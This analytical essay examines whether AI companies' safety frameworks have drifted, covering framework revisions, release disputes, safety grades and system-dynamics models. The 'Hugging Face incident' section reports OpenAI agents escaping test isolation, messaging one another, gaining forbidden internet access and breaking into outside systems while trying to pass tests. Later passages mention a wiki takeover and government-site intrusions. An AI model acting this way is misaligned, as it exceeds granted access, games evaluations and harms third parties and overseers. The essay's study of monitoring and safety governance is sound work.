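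Frameworks suit this purpose because the first published version provides a fixed reference point, as the manufacturer's greasing interval did for the jackscrew. The timing of a revision is less useful because rivals now release models so often. If the seven companies in Segreto's count released flagship models at random and equally often, a company that revised its framework on an arbitrary day in 2023 would have had a 27% chance that a rival had released one in the previous two weeks. In the first half of 2026, the chance would have been 78%. A revision that comes just after a rival's release is therefore hardly evidence that the release prompted it.

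The direction of a change and the reason given for it are more informative than the fact that a change occurred. Companies prefer to say that they have learned something, so that explanation is weak evidence of learning. A company that cites competition is easier to believe because that reason is less flattering.

### Three years of revisions

The table lists the main changes at Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of the Anthropic entries come from the changelog in the company's current framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

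| Date | Change | Company's reason | Rivals' recent moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first framework and promises to pause if its safeguards are not ready | Dangerous abilities could emerge rapidly | None had a framework |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its first framework | To plan for growing capabilities | Anthropic's framework |
| October 2024 | Anthropic allows six months between full assessments instead of three, and adds a threshold for AI research | Frequent tests crowded out thorough ones | 16 companies had promised frameworks in May |
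| March 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes, and stops promising to define the next level's tests in advance | Dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels | xAI's draft framework in February |
| April 2025 | OpenAI strengthens its rules on safeguards, drops persuasion as a tracked risk, and may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a risky model without comparable safeguards | To focus on the most severe harms | Anthropic's revision two weeks earlier |
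| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more kinds of insider from the thieves its current security standard must stop | Few employees could steal a model, and the main danger lay elsewhere | OpenAI's revision a month earlier |
| February 2026 | Anthropic ends its promise to pause regardless of competitors, and adds regular risk reports with some outside review | A company that paused alone could leave the least careful ones in front | New models from OpenAI and Google that month |
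| April 2026 | Anthropic lets its oversight trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | None given | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
| July 2026 | Anthropic shares complete risk reports with at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff | Some information is too sensitive for a growing company | OpenAI's and Google's continuing releases |
| August 2026 | OpenAI announces a rewrite | Models have outgrown the old framework | Anthropic had just said it need not pause |

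Google DeepMind adopted its first framework within months of Anthropic's. METR found that by December 2025, version 3.0 covered harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) as well as weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. This was a wider range than Anthropic's or OpenAI's framework covered at the time, which fits learning better than normalization.

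Anthropic's October 2024 revision is consistent with both drift and learning. The company's reason for testing less often is plausible, and the new threshold made the policy stricter. But Anthropic also replaced some numerical testing rules with general ones, because new research could make the numbers outdated. General rules can be better, but they are also harder for outsiders to check.

OpenAI's revision of April 2025 is just as mixed. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for reducing risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version "clearly better" than the old one, partly because it addressed misaligned models used inside the company, but also "totally inadequate". In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi rejected OpenAI's argument that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm.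 AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* singled out the clause about rivals, which is the kind of clause that normalization predicts.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month it first put the standard into effect. It cited neither a rival nor a new finding about safety. It argued that the main danger came from users who get round a model's safeguards rather than from people who steal the model, and this may well be right. But it made the argument just as the requirement was about to become a burden, and the test would miss that timing because it codes only for safety news and competitors' moves.

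### The end of the unilateral pause

The most important revision came in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original commitment as a promise to pause development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready in time. The new policy still requires a delay in only two situations, both involving highly capable models. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk of catastrophe.

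The duty in the first situation lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so a rival's progress can end it even if Anthropic's own model has become no safer. Under Barkett and colleagues' criteria, this is the clearest sign of normalization in the record. However, the company says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had found its thresholds ambiguous, because models could pass quick tests of biological knowledge without being clearly dangerous. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. The US government had also moved slowly on AI safety, and Anthropic doubted that it could provide the strictest safeguards by itself.

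Ambiguous test results are safety information, but they justify clearer thresholds or more caution, not dropping a promise to pause even if others don't. The reason for dropping that promise is competition. Anthropic says so openly, but adds that it has not yet faced the situation it fears, in which it pauses while less careful companies continue.

A better argument for the change is that penalizing a company for an honest finding can discourage honest findings, just as rewarding workers for clean records discourages them from reporting incidents. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think that Anthropic had given in to the pressure. If honest findings were being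 discouraged, a weaker promise with fuller reports might be safer than a strong promise that tempted people to overlook such capabilities.

Vaughan's theory also fits the episode badly. The engineers in her account thought the flights were safe, but Anthropic's leaders described a danger and argued publicly that pausing alone could make it worse. That is closer to a calculated risk, though it would count as normalization under Barkett and colleagues' test because it followed competition. The calculation could still have been wrong even if the leaders never stopped noticing the danger.

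Taken together, Anthropic's revisions since February 2026 increase what it must report and reduce the circumstances in which it must stop.

### Disputes over individual releases

A company can also keep its framework but apply it loosely. Gallagher describes three disputes over whether companies did this, drawn from work by the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them.

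GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was OpenAI's first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. Critics said that this level required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the requirement's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act independently over long periods. OpenAI had no robust way to measure that ability, so missing data counted in favour of going ahead, as it had on the night before Challenger's launch.

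That same month Google updated Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3. The updated version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework requires a new evaluation after a material improvement. A spokesperson first said that the evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then that additional tests had confirmed the model was safe. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, but Google has not confirmed this.

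In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule against deploying a model that lied in more than half of its answers on a certain test. One week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9% on that test, and argued that the rule did not apply to a model made for coding. A week is hardly enough time for drift, so the rule seems never to have had much force.

These cases show that when a company and its critics disagree about what a framework means, no independent body settles the question before the release. The cases come from a watchdog that looks for violations, so they don't show how often releases comply.

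The law does little to change this. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a separate, thinner document to comply with California's Senate Bill 53 before the law took effect. OpenAI (2026) has also published a separate document on its legal obligations. It keeps its Preparedness Framework as the foundation and notes that some of its practices go beyond the law. Companies can then weaken any promises that exceed their legal obligations without breaking the law. The maximum penalty under Senate Bill 53 is $1 million per violation, a tiny sum for companies of this size.

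### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, grades AI companies twice a year. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. No company got better than a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential disaster. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold.

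Of the eight companies that the institute had also graded in winter 2025, four did worse overall, three stayed the same and one improved. Part of the overall decline may come from two indicators the institute had added, one on serious incidents and one on military use, because companies were likely to lose marks on both.

The grades have other limits. Each expert chose how to weight the evidence, and the institute published only averages, so outsiders cannot recalculate them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several panel members share the institute's strong concerns about advanced AI. Four companies did not answer its questionnaire. One of them, Mistral, objected that the approach penalizes companies that publish their models' weights and leave safety controls to customers.

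The finding about pause promises is firmer than the grades because readers can compare the old and new policies. The finding shows which way the promises changed, but readers can't tell from an expert panel's grade whether a company lowered its standard through habit, calculation or better knowledge. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, just before the events that best show how OpenAI responds to danger.

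### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mostly looking for ways to pass the tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI missed the warnings.

In late May an OpenAI team noticed that an AI agent was exchanging messages with other agents, and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On 4 July heavy activity by such agents caused an outage in a shared service. The managers who handled the outage did not know about the messages or understand what they meant. Their staff closed a known security hole and rebuilt the service, and the company resumed testing. By 8 July the agents could again access the internet and communicate with each other. Within days they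 broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on 19 July, and on 20 July they linked it to the break-in, which Hugging Face had announced four days earlier.

Structural secrecy explains much of this, since people inside the company had the important information some six weeks before the managers needed it. The repair also matches Marais and Leveson's archetype of fixing symptoms, because restoring the service removed the visible problem and the reason to look further. False assurance may have played a part, since the repair seemed to have worked. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone resumed the tests quickly because of a release date, so the role of production pressure remains a guess.

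Normalization of deviance explains less, because the managers at OpenAI never examined this danger, let alone accepted it.

The company had not removed a protection either. OpenAI already had a system that monitored models' written reasoning, but it focused the system on the uses it thought most dangerous and did not run it on these tests. When staff later ran the current version on records of the incident, they found it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Here the safety boundary had moved towards OpenAI's practice, rather than the reverse, because the models had become more capable. Neither drift nor learning describes this well, and it could happen to a company that follows all its rules.

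OpenAI's response looks like learning. The company published a detailed report and let two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate independently. It now has clearer rules on who must hear about a warning, who may stop a test and who may approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

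But organizations that drift also reform after accidents, as NASA did after the Apollo fire, and the drive for reform can fade, as it does in Bhardwaj and Akkermans's simulation. Changes made within weeks of a frightening incident are therefore consistent with both drift and learning. If developers kept the burdensome changes for several years without another incident, that would be evidence of learning rather than drift.

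OpenAI also showed signs of reluctance to discuss incidents publicly. Fortune (2026) reported in July that its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about the incident while the company was still investigating. In September, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, and that the company had failed to disclose the takeover.

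### OpenAI's pauses

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed the two-week training pause described earlier. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any development for safety reasons, and noted that the company's framework had committed it to pause at the Critical level.

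A written threshold had thus led to an expensive delay. OpenAI also paused without its main rival, Anthropic, which had maintained four days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In July the AI Safety Index had criticized every company that endorsed a slowdown for making it conditional on others joining in. Under Barkett and colleagues' test, OpenAI's pause is the strongest sign of learning in the record, because it followed new evidence about a model and a rival declined to match it.

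OpenAI also had less pleasant reasons to slow down. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September, with Astra in heavy use, the company was also so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

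OpenAI may have recognized the danger late, too. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that some experts took the Hugging Face incident as proof that the company's models had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, only High. It confirmed the Critical rating for Astra on 1 September and released the model to businesses within days.

OpenAI reports that it then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It had already disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorization. On 28 September it postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's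 head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

The postponement is better evidence of learning than a pause after a break-in, because staff found the problem before release and managers accepted a delay. The second training pause is harder to interpret, because it shows both that the company was willing to stop again and that the August measures had not solved the problem.

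### Who has to prove what

OpenAI has also begun to shift the burden of proof. In March 2025 its former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, accused it of rewriting the history of its cautious release of GPT-2 in 2019. He read a new company statement as favouring release unless there was overwhelming evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025).

Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue certain frontier training runs. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. In November the company added a review at each step from research to staff use to public release. Barkett and colleagues recommend this kind of requirement to show that the next step is safe.

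OpenAI admits that safety cases for AI are still an aspiration and that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft. AI safety cases could also become a formality if no outsider judges them. NASA's waivers required signed documents and extra reviews, but these requirements didn't stop the shuttle from flying.

Outside oversight has grown in some respects since the summer. Besides allowing embedded assessors, OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety requirements and backed California bills on independent assessments and standards for AI auditors. These steps work against the fourth mechanism, the weakening of independent oversight. But the company still chooses its assessors, and in the confidence trap a good working relationship can gradually replace checking.

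### Resignations and public warnings

Barkett and colleagues suggest treating the accounts of departing researchers as evidence. Several well-known people left OpenAI in 2024, including Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders. Some who left AI companies in these years said that standards had eroded as releases went out and nothing visibly went wrong. More safety staff left OpenAI in 2026, and by August it had lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two others who had led safety or alignment work, Axios reports. According to Siddiqui, more people resigned and warnings from former researchers spread widely before a September staff meeting at which Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies.

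If several people from different teams independently describe the same decline, their accounts deserve weight. But people who think standards are improving have less reason to resign, and much less reason to write about it. A fair study would also interview those who stayed and count departures from teams outside safety. Turnover is high in an industry where skilled researchers can easily find other work, so the number of departures alone is weak evidence of decline.

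Resignations can also change the company by starting a reinforcing loop, in which the people most likely to object leave and the next objection is weaker. Or they can act as a balancing loop, if fear of losing more staff persuades managers to slow down, as Freedman believed. OpenAI's pauses suggest that the balancing loop was operating in August and September 2026. That loop depends on the company having researchers it can't easily replace, and it may weaken as AI systems do more of the research.

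OpenAI's rewrite of its framework could be a clearer test than any of these episodes. The old version forced the company into a costly pause, and OpenAI announced the rewrite in the same statement as the pause. If the new version still requires OpenAI to stop at a stated level of danger, whatever its rivals do, the company will have kept the rule after finding out what it costs. If that requirement becomes conditional on what competitors do, as it did at Anthropic, better monitoring and longer safety documents would not make up for the change.

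## Can the models be calibrated to AI releases?

Framework revisions and pauses show how developers reacted to danger, but not how fast the safety margin is changing. A simulation could estimate that rate if it were calibrated to records from AI companies, meaning that its parameters were chosen so that its output matched the measured data.

### What calibration requires

The modeller starts with a guess, runs the simulation, compares the output with the record and adjusts the parameters until the error stops shrinking. A common measure of the error is:

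mean squared error = average of (simulated value − actual value)².

Calibration requires a time series of the quantity that the model simulates, with more observations than the model has free parameters. A straight line has two free parameters and can pass exactly through any two points, so a perfect fit to two points is no evidence that the relationship is linear. A simulation with 20 free parameters and ten observations has the same problem.

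Finally, the modeller should hold some data back, for example by fitting the model to 2023–2025 and then predicting 2026. Tuning can make almost any flexible model match the years it was fitted to, so the held-back year is the real test of whether it can predict.

### Different parameters, same past

Even a long record may not settle what the parameters are. Modellers call a parameter identifiable if the data can single out its value. In the toy model of release cadence, each release removes a share of the safety margin and corrections restore it after a delay. Here are two versions of that model, again with invented numbers:

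| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin lost per release | 5% | 20% |
| Correction delay | 12 months | 3 months |
| Margin with one release every two months | 77% | 77% |
| Margin after six months without corrections | 66% | 42% |
| Margin three months after a switch to two releases a month | 64% | 49% |

A company that released a model every two months for ten years would have a steady margin of 77% in both versions. If its managers then moved everyone who makes corrections to another project for six months, the margin would fall much further in version B. Another ten years of steady releases would not have revealed this difference, but a change of pace would, as the last row shows. AI developers have changed their pace several times since 2023, which would make the parameters easier to identify if anyone had measured the margin.

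Only records from an overloaded team could show how output changes at large backlogs, which the overload model needs to predict. The output of the test team in the earlier example peaks at 11.25 findings a week, when its backlog reaches 90, and then falls. Suppose a second team has the same output up to that point, but stays at 11.25 as its backlog grows further. The two teams' records would be identical as long as both backlogs stayed below 90. At a backlog of 130, with ten new findings a week, the first team would collapse, while the second would reduce its backlog by 1.25 findings a week.

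### Calibrated models in other fields

*Protecting the Force* (Minami and Madnick, 2007) simulates vehicle accidents in the US Army. In the model, commanders respond to a rise in accidents by ordering immediate safety measures. These prevent some accidents, but they also add stress and cut into soldiers' rest, which causes others. Lessons from accidents improve training only after about a year. When the model included the deployments to Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, the simulated accident rate closely followed the actual one from 1998 to 2006.

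The close fit is weak evidence, because the record had only nine yearly averages. The model had 18 constants and nine curves with assumed shapes. The researchers also set nine numbers for the change in enemy threat, missions and soldiers at each of the three deployments. They held back no data to test the model. Serious accidents averaged 2.8 a month in 1998–2001, 3.5 in 2002 and 7.5 in 2003–2006. A model with no feedback loops could reproduce those steps by assuming that accidents rise with the number of missions. Minami and Madnick called their model a proof of concept and said it still needed monthly data, among other things.

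*System Dynamics Modelling of Occupational Safety* (Moizer, 1999) compares its simulation with three years of monthly accident data from a department of 57 people. The simulation averaged 5.45 accidents a month and the department 5.33. The match for individual months was poor, with a typical error of 111% of the actual number. Moizer found this acceptable because less than 1% of the mean squared error came from a difference in averages, and 88% came from ups and downs that the model was not meant to reproduce.

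The simulation's mean squared error was 6.63, slightly worse than the 6.45 from guessing 5.33 accidents for every month. Much of this error is due to chance, because the monthly counts are small. If accidents happen at random at an average rate of 5.33 a month, even a forecaster who knows that rate exactly can expect a mean squared error of 5.33. Three years of such data could hardly distinguish a good model from a bad one.

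Moizer also compared simulated and recorded hazards over 18 months and found that they differed systematically. Moizer suggested that the simulation might be more accurate than the firm's records, which is possible because workers may deal with hazards without reporting them. But modellers cannot test a model if they trust it over the data whenever the two disagree.

The best example of calibration is the model from the bank study mentioned earlier, in which shortcuts taken in busy periods became the norm. Oliva and Sterman's *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime* calibrated it with statistical estimates, interviews, observation and archival data. Oliva (1996), in *Empirical Validation of a Dynamic Hypothesis*, describes the approach in a lending office of a major British bank. He fitted each part of the model separately, using the data most directly related to it. For instance, to learn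 how staff respond to a growing workload, a modeller can put the recorded workload into the equation for that response and compare the result with the recorded time per loan. Each part then has only a few parameters, and mistakes elsewhere in the model can't distort the estimate.

The bank model still describes a single organization, and Oliva accepts that people can gain confidence in a model but can't verify it. The model's great advantage is that loan decisions are frequent, so researchers could watch quality erode without waiting for a disaster. An AI developer's test findings are more like loan decisions than accidents in how often they occur.

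### Who holds the data

Papers on AI risk often use "calibration" in a looser sense. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI development, sets one parameter so that its hazard calculation gives 40%. That target is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, about a somewhat different scenario, and the paper calls its calibration an illustrative scenario. The calibrated model is useful for comparing policies under that judgement, but its hazard figure is not a measurement.

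To calibrate the overload, confidence-trap and cadence models in the stricter sense, researchers would need the following data.

| Model | Parameter | Nearest measurement at an AI company | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | New problems per week | Findings reported by testers | Developers |
| Overload | Normal resolution rate | Findings resolved in an ordinary week | Developers |
| Overload | Desired resolution time | Time from first tests to planned release | Developers; testers have made a few estimates public |
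| Overload | Stress curve | Findings resolved per week at different backlogs | No known measurement |
| Confidence trap | Common failures per month | Outages, withdrawn updates and minor incidents | Developers; partly public |
| Confidence trap | Speed of updating standards | Dates and content of changes to safety frameworks and laws | Public |
| Confidence trap | Protective capacity | Share of model activity under monitoring, time needed to stop a model | Developers; a few figures are public |
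| Confidence trap | Trust and normal cooperation | Share of checks that regulators leave to the developer | No known measurement |
| Confidence trap | Whistleblowing threshold | None | No known measurement |
| Cadence | Releases per month | Release dates | Public |
| Cadence | Correction time | Time from the release of a fault to its repair | Developers; a few cases are public |
| Cadence | Margin lost per release | None | No known measurement |

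The overload model is the closest to being usable. A developer that records when each finding arrives and when it is resolved already has three of the four items, and could estimate the stress curve from busy periods. The confidence trap model is the furthest from usable, because its outcome depends on trust and cooperation. Even its delays, as documented in Bhardwaj and Akkermans's *When operators and regulators fall into a confidence trap*, are conjectures, often in multiples of three or six months.

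*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lists similar data needs. It estimates the yearly harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks using illustrative values, which it says a mature version would replace with structured expert estimates, records of past incidents, tests on practice networks and audited measurements of safeguards. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a model of when to release an AI system, fills gaps in its data by asking a panel of AI judges to estimate capabilities from benchmark results. All the judges run on GPT-5.1 so that no model under assessment rates itself. Because they share a model, they may also share the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts.

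### Many scores, few releases and fewer incidents

Release dates are plentiful, but they provide less information than their number suggests. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, counted how often five leading developers beat their own best score on a set of benchmarks. They found 388 such advances, but one release can bring an advance on many benchmarks at once. OpenAI's 127 advances were spread over 17 benchmarks, an average of between seven and eight on each. The gaps between major releases given earlier imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each made about a dozen major releases from early 2023 to mid-August 2026, or 35 to 40 in all. Researchers also need to know how long testers had with each model and what went wrong after its release, but for most of these releases that information isn't public.

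Dave and colleagues used their data in a simulation of how companies, regulators and customers react to test scores. They labelled each of the 12 assumptions behind the simulation's main result as calibrated, anchored (broadly supported by evidence) or stipulated (chosen by the modellers). Only the release interval, about three months, was labelled calibrated. The incident rate was stipulated. Each company starts with a 20% chance of an incident per month, and 7% of incidents are critical. At those rates, a company would have a critical incident about every six years. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, informed this choice but did not determine it.

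There seems to be no agreed count of serious incidents at AI developers. At OpenAI, at least three cases of agents interfering with outside systems became public in the summer and autumn of 2026: the break-in at Hugging Face, the takeover of a German wiki page and the unauthorized entry into government websites. If such incidents occur at random, three in a given period are compatible with a true average of about 0.6 to 8.8. Researchers would need about 70 incidents in total across two periods of equal length to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate had doubled. The three incidents may also not be independent, since they happened within months at a single company.

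Minor incidents are more common and could be used instead, but many may go unreported. In the Army, serious vehicle accidents became 2.7 times as frequent between 1998–2001 and 2003–2006, while total recorded accidents rose by only 13%. Minami and Madnick suspect that units at war stopped reporting many of the minor ones. Reporting could also fall at an AI company just before a release, when its testers are busiest.

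### Speeding up an old model

With so little AI data, a modeller might take a model from aviation and shorten its timescale. If AI companies move ten times as fast as airlines, perhaps everything in the confidence trap happens ten times as fast too.

To do this properly, the modeller has to change every constant that contains a unit of time. The constant that sets the number of failures per month rises tenfold. The 13 delays shrink to a tenth, as do the two constants that convert a monthly failure rate into lost productivity and perceived risk. One of these two conversion constants is easy to miss because the documentation lists it without a unit of time. The public warning then comes in month 5 instead of month 52, and the disaster in about month 6 instead of month 63. Nothing else changes, including the size of the disaster and which policies prevent it. The modeller has only relabelled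 the time axis, so the exercise provides no information about AI.

Shortening only the delays changes the model's behavior. Engineers would forget ten times as fast without having more failures to learn from. Failures would never fall below about 2.2 a year, whereas in the original run they fall to 1.0 a year within four years.

The next table shows whether it matters which delays stay long when the rest shrink. Whistleblowing is switched off to keep the comparison simple. In the last row, everything speeds up except the regulator's three delays, in perceiving risk, building trust and changing protective capacity.

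| What runs ten times faster | Month of disaster | Operator safety at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 61 | 0.50 |
| Everything | About 6 | 0.50 |
| Everything except the regulator's three delays | About 25 | 0.33 |

The slow regulator delays the disaster because it takes years to build up the trust that makes it relax. Meanwhile, the company and its industry drift by the equivalent of 20 years, so the company is much less safe when the disaster comes. The regulator's slowness then delays the repair too. A modeller who assumed that all delays shrink together would mispredict both when the disaster happens and how unsafe the company is by then.

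Some delays at AI companies have shrunk. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an updated version of o4-mini less than a week after releasing it, and Anthropic's automated system completed a set of safety tests in 48 hours. Other delays depend on people. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety argument took three months, and Apollo Research's first assessment inside OpenAI will take four. New testers need time to learn a company's systems, trials with human participants take about as long as they ever did, and lawmakers still have to draft, negotiate and vote on bills.

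Accident investigations can be even slower. The NTSB took nearly three years to publish its findings on Alaska Airlines flight 261. In that time, six more models would have come out at OpenAI's 2023–2024 pace of one major release every 161 days, and 14 at a pace of one every 75 days. AI may shorten investigations too, for example by searching through logs, but researchers would have to measure each of these delays separately because no single factor of ten applies to all of them.

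### What researchers can do now

One option is to run a model over a range of values. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast companies should develop AI, assumes a 75% risk at full speed and considers ten versions of how safety research might help. In some, safety research also speeds up AI development.

Suppose, in the toy model of cadence, that a company releases an AI model every two and a half months, each release removes between 1% and 10% of the margin, and correction takes between 3 and 24 months. The margin then settles anywhere from 51% to 99%, which is too wide a range to be useful as a forecast. Doubling the pace lowers the margin throughout this range, by one percentage point at the favourable end and by 17 at the other. The size of the effect depends almost entirely on the loss per release and the correction time, which outsiders don't know, so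 measuring them would be more useful than refining the model.

Modelers could also fit one loop at a time, as Oliva did. A developer could use a year of weekly records from a test team to estimate how fast findings arrive and how the team's output changes with its backlog. This would provide 52 observations for three or four parameters, enough to hold some back for validation, without waiting for an accident. Records from several teams would be better, because they would probably cover a wider range of backlogs.

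Data can also rule out a model's structure without determining its parameters. If a team's output stayed high through very long backlogs, the overload model would not apply to that team. In the confidence trap model, standards stop changing when failures are rare. But Anthropic and OpenAI have changed their safety frameworks every few months, including in years with few known incidents, so this pattern doesn't fit them well so far. This is only a rough test, because every routine revision in the model improves the standard, while some of the companies' revisions loosened theirs.

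Forrester used the same logic in a model of urban decay. Richardson recounts in *Building Confidence in Exploratory Models* that Forrester deliberately left out the suburbs. If the model city had not decayed, Forrester would have had to conclude that suburbs were crucial. It did decay, which suggested that a city's internal workings could be enough to cause decay. A modeller could similarly remove competition from a model of an AI company and see whether the safety margin still shrinks.

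Richardson proposes six ways to build confidence in a model that nobody has fitted to data. The modeller should describe a clear problem that develops over time, explain the structure in small steps, and show which loop produces which behaviour. They should also test rival explanations, run many simulations, and describe each parameter change as a real-world event. For example, instead of "raise the parameter by 20%", they could write "the company takes a year to hire a tester instead of six months". Richardson adds that individual numbers may be invented as long as the observable ratios between them are realistic. In a model of release testing, for example, the number of findings per tester should be a believable workload.

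Most of these tests would improve any of the models discussed so far. Rudolph and Repenning ran thousands of simulations, so they easily meet the one about many runs. The weakness is that Richardson gains confidence when a model behaves as people expect, even though modellers usually build those expectations into the model. When the behaviour is surprising, he suggests that the modeller should either correct an error or learn something new, but the tests don't show which. In one of his own models, an academic field that tried to recruit faster grew more slowly. Without data, a reader has to decide from the explanation alone whether that is an insight or a mistake.

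### Useful guides or false precision

Forrester defended uncalibrated models in the 1960s. He argued that a precise statement can be useful before it is accurate, because assumed numbers "will tell us the kinds of things which can happen". Researchers can improve the numbers later if the result seems important. Without a model, people usually rely on their own judgement, which is also uncalibrated, and the bathtub test showed that they often can't work out how a single stock will change.

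A model can also reveal options that a manager might overlook. In Minami and Madnick's simulation, sending more soldiers on the same number of missions reduced accidents, because the soldiers shared the work and were less tired. Lim's *Enhancing Vehicle Safety Management in Training Deployments* (2008) combined accident reports and interviews with safety experts in two simulations for another organization. In these simulations, a supervisor's workload affected a driver's safety more than the driver's own workload did. A manager can easily test an idea like that in one unit.

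The argument against publishing uncalibrated models is that readers remember the number and forget the assumptions. "Disaster in month 63" sounds like a finding, although Bhardwaj and Akkermans chose their values to resemble a particular crash. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes a 75% risk at full speed, but someone could easily quote that figure as a result. According to Richardson, some system dynamicists, including Sterman, now suggest that models without hard data are unsuitable for publication. That standard would be too strict for AI, where the data may come too late to help. Clear labels, like those in the appendix by Dave and colleagues, make misreading less likely, at least for readers who check the appendix.

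Whether a model contains invented numbers matters less than how much a decision depends on them. Suppose a developer is considering whether to staff its test team for busy periods rather than for the average week. The extra testers could prevent a disaster if an overloaded team's output does collapse, and otherwise the company has spent some money on salaries and gets through its findings sooner. The developer can therefore act on the overload model without knowing the exact stress curve. By contrast, a regulator who wanted to set cooperation at 0.3 because the confidence-trap simulation avoids a disaster at that level would be relying on the number itself, and nobody knows what 0.3 means in practice.

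## Which early-warning indicators the models suggest

A developer can watch for the changes a model predicts without first calibrating the model. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that a safety assumption has failed or become dangerously weak, and that someone must act to prevent an accident. A count of accidents or incidents is a lagging indicator, because it changes only after something has gone wrong.

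Lagging indicators can improve while the safety margin shrinks. In the confidence-trap simulation, common failures became rarer for four years while protective capacity declined. Rasmussen argues in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management* that reliable operation is necessary for safety but not sufficient, so a plant with few stoppages is not necessarily safe. Nobody can measure the safety margin directly at an AI company, so indicators have to track what uses it up.

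### Indicators from each model

| Model | Indicator | Who could measure it | How early it would move | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization of deviance | Share of findings that staff waive or move to a lower severity class | Developer; outside assessors with access to its records | Possibly years; NASA waived its rule on backup seals about three years before Challenger | Loosen the severity scale so that fewer findings need a waiver |
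| Production pressure | Days that testers have with the near-final model | Developer; outside testers | Weeks before release, once there is a schedule | Start the clock on an unfinished version |
| Production pressure | Hours that safety staff spend on planned safety work | Developer | Months; in the capability-trap example, maintenance fell four months before output did | Relabel launch work as safety work |
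| Overload | Number and age of open findings | Developer | Weeks or months, but less if deadlines are short | Merge findings, close them early or stop reporting them |
| Confidence trap | Time since the last substantial change to tests and thresholds | Anyone, if the developer publishes them | Years | Publish cosmetic revisions |
| Confidence trap | Share of reviews by people whom the developer neither chose nor pays | Regulators; outsiders, if the developer names its reviewers | Years | Give independent reviewers little access |
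| Confidence trap | Internal warnings that have had no answer by a deadline | Developer; a regulator with a confidential reporting channel | Weeks or months; about six weeks in the Hugging Face incident | Send empty replies, or discourage written warnings |

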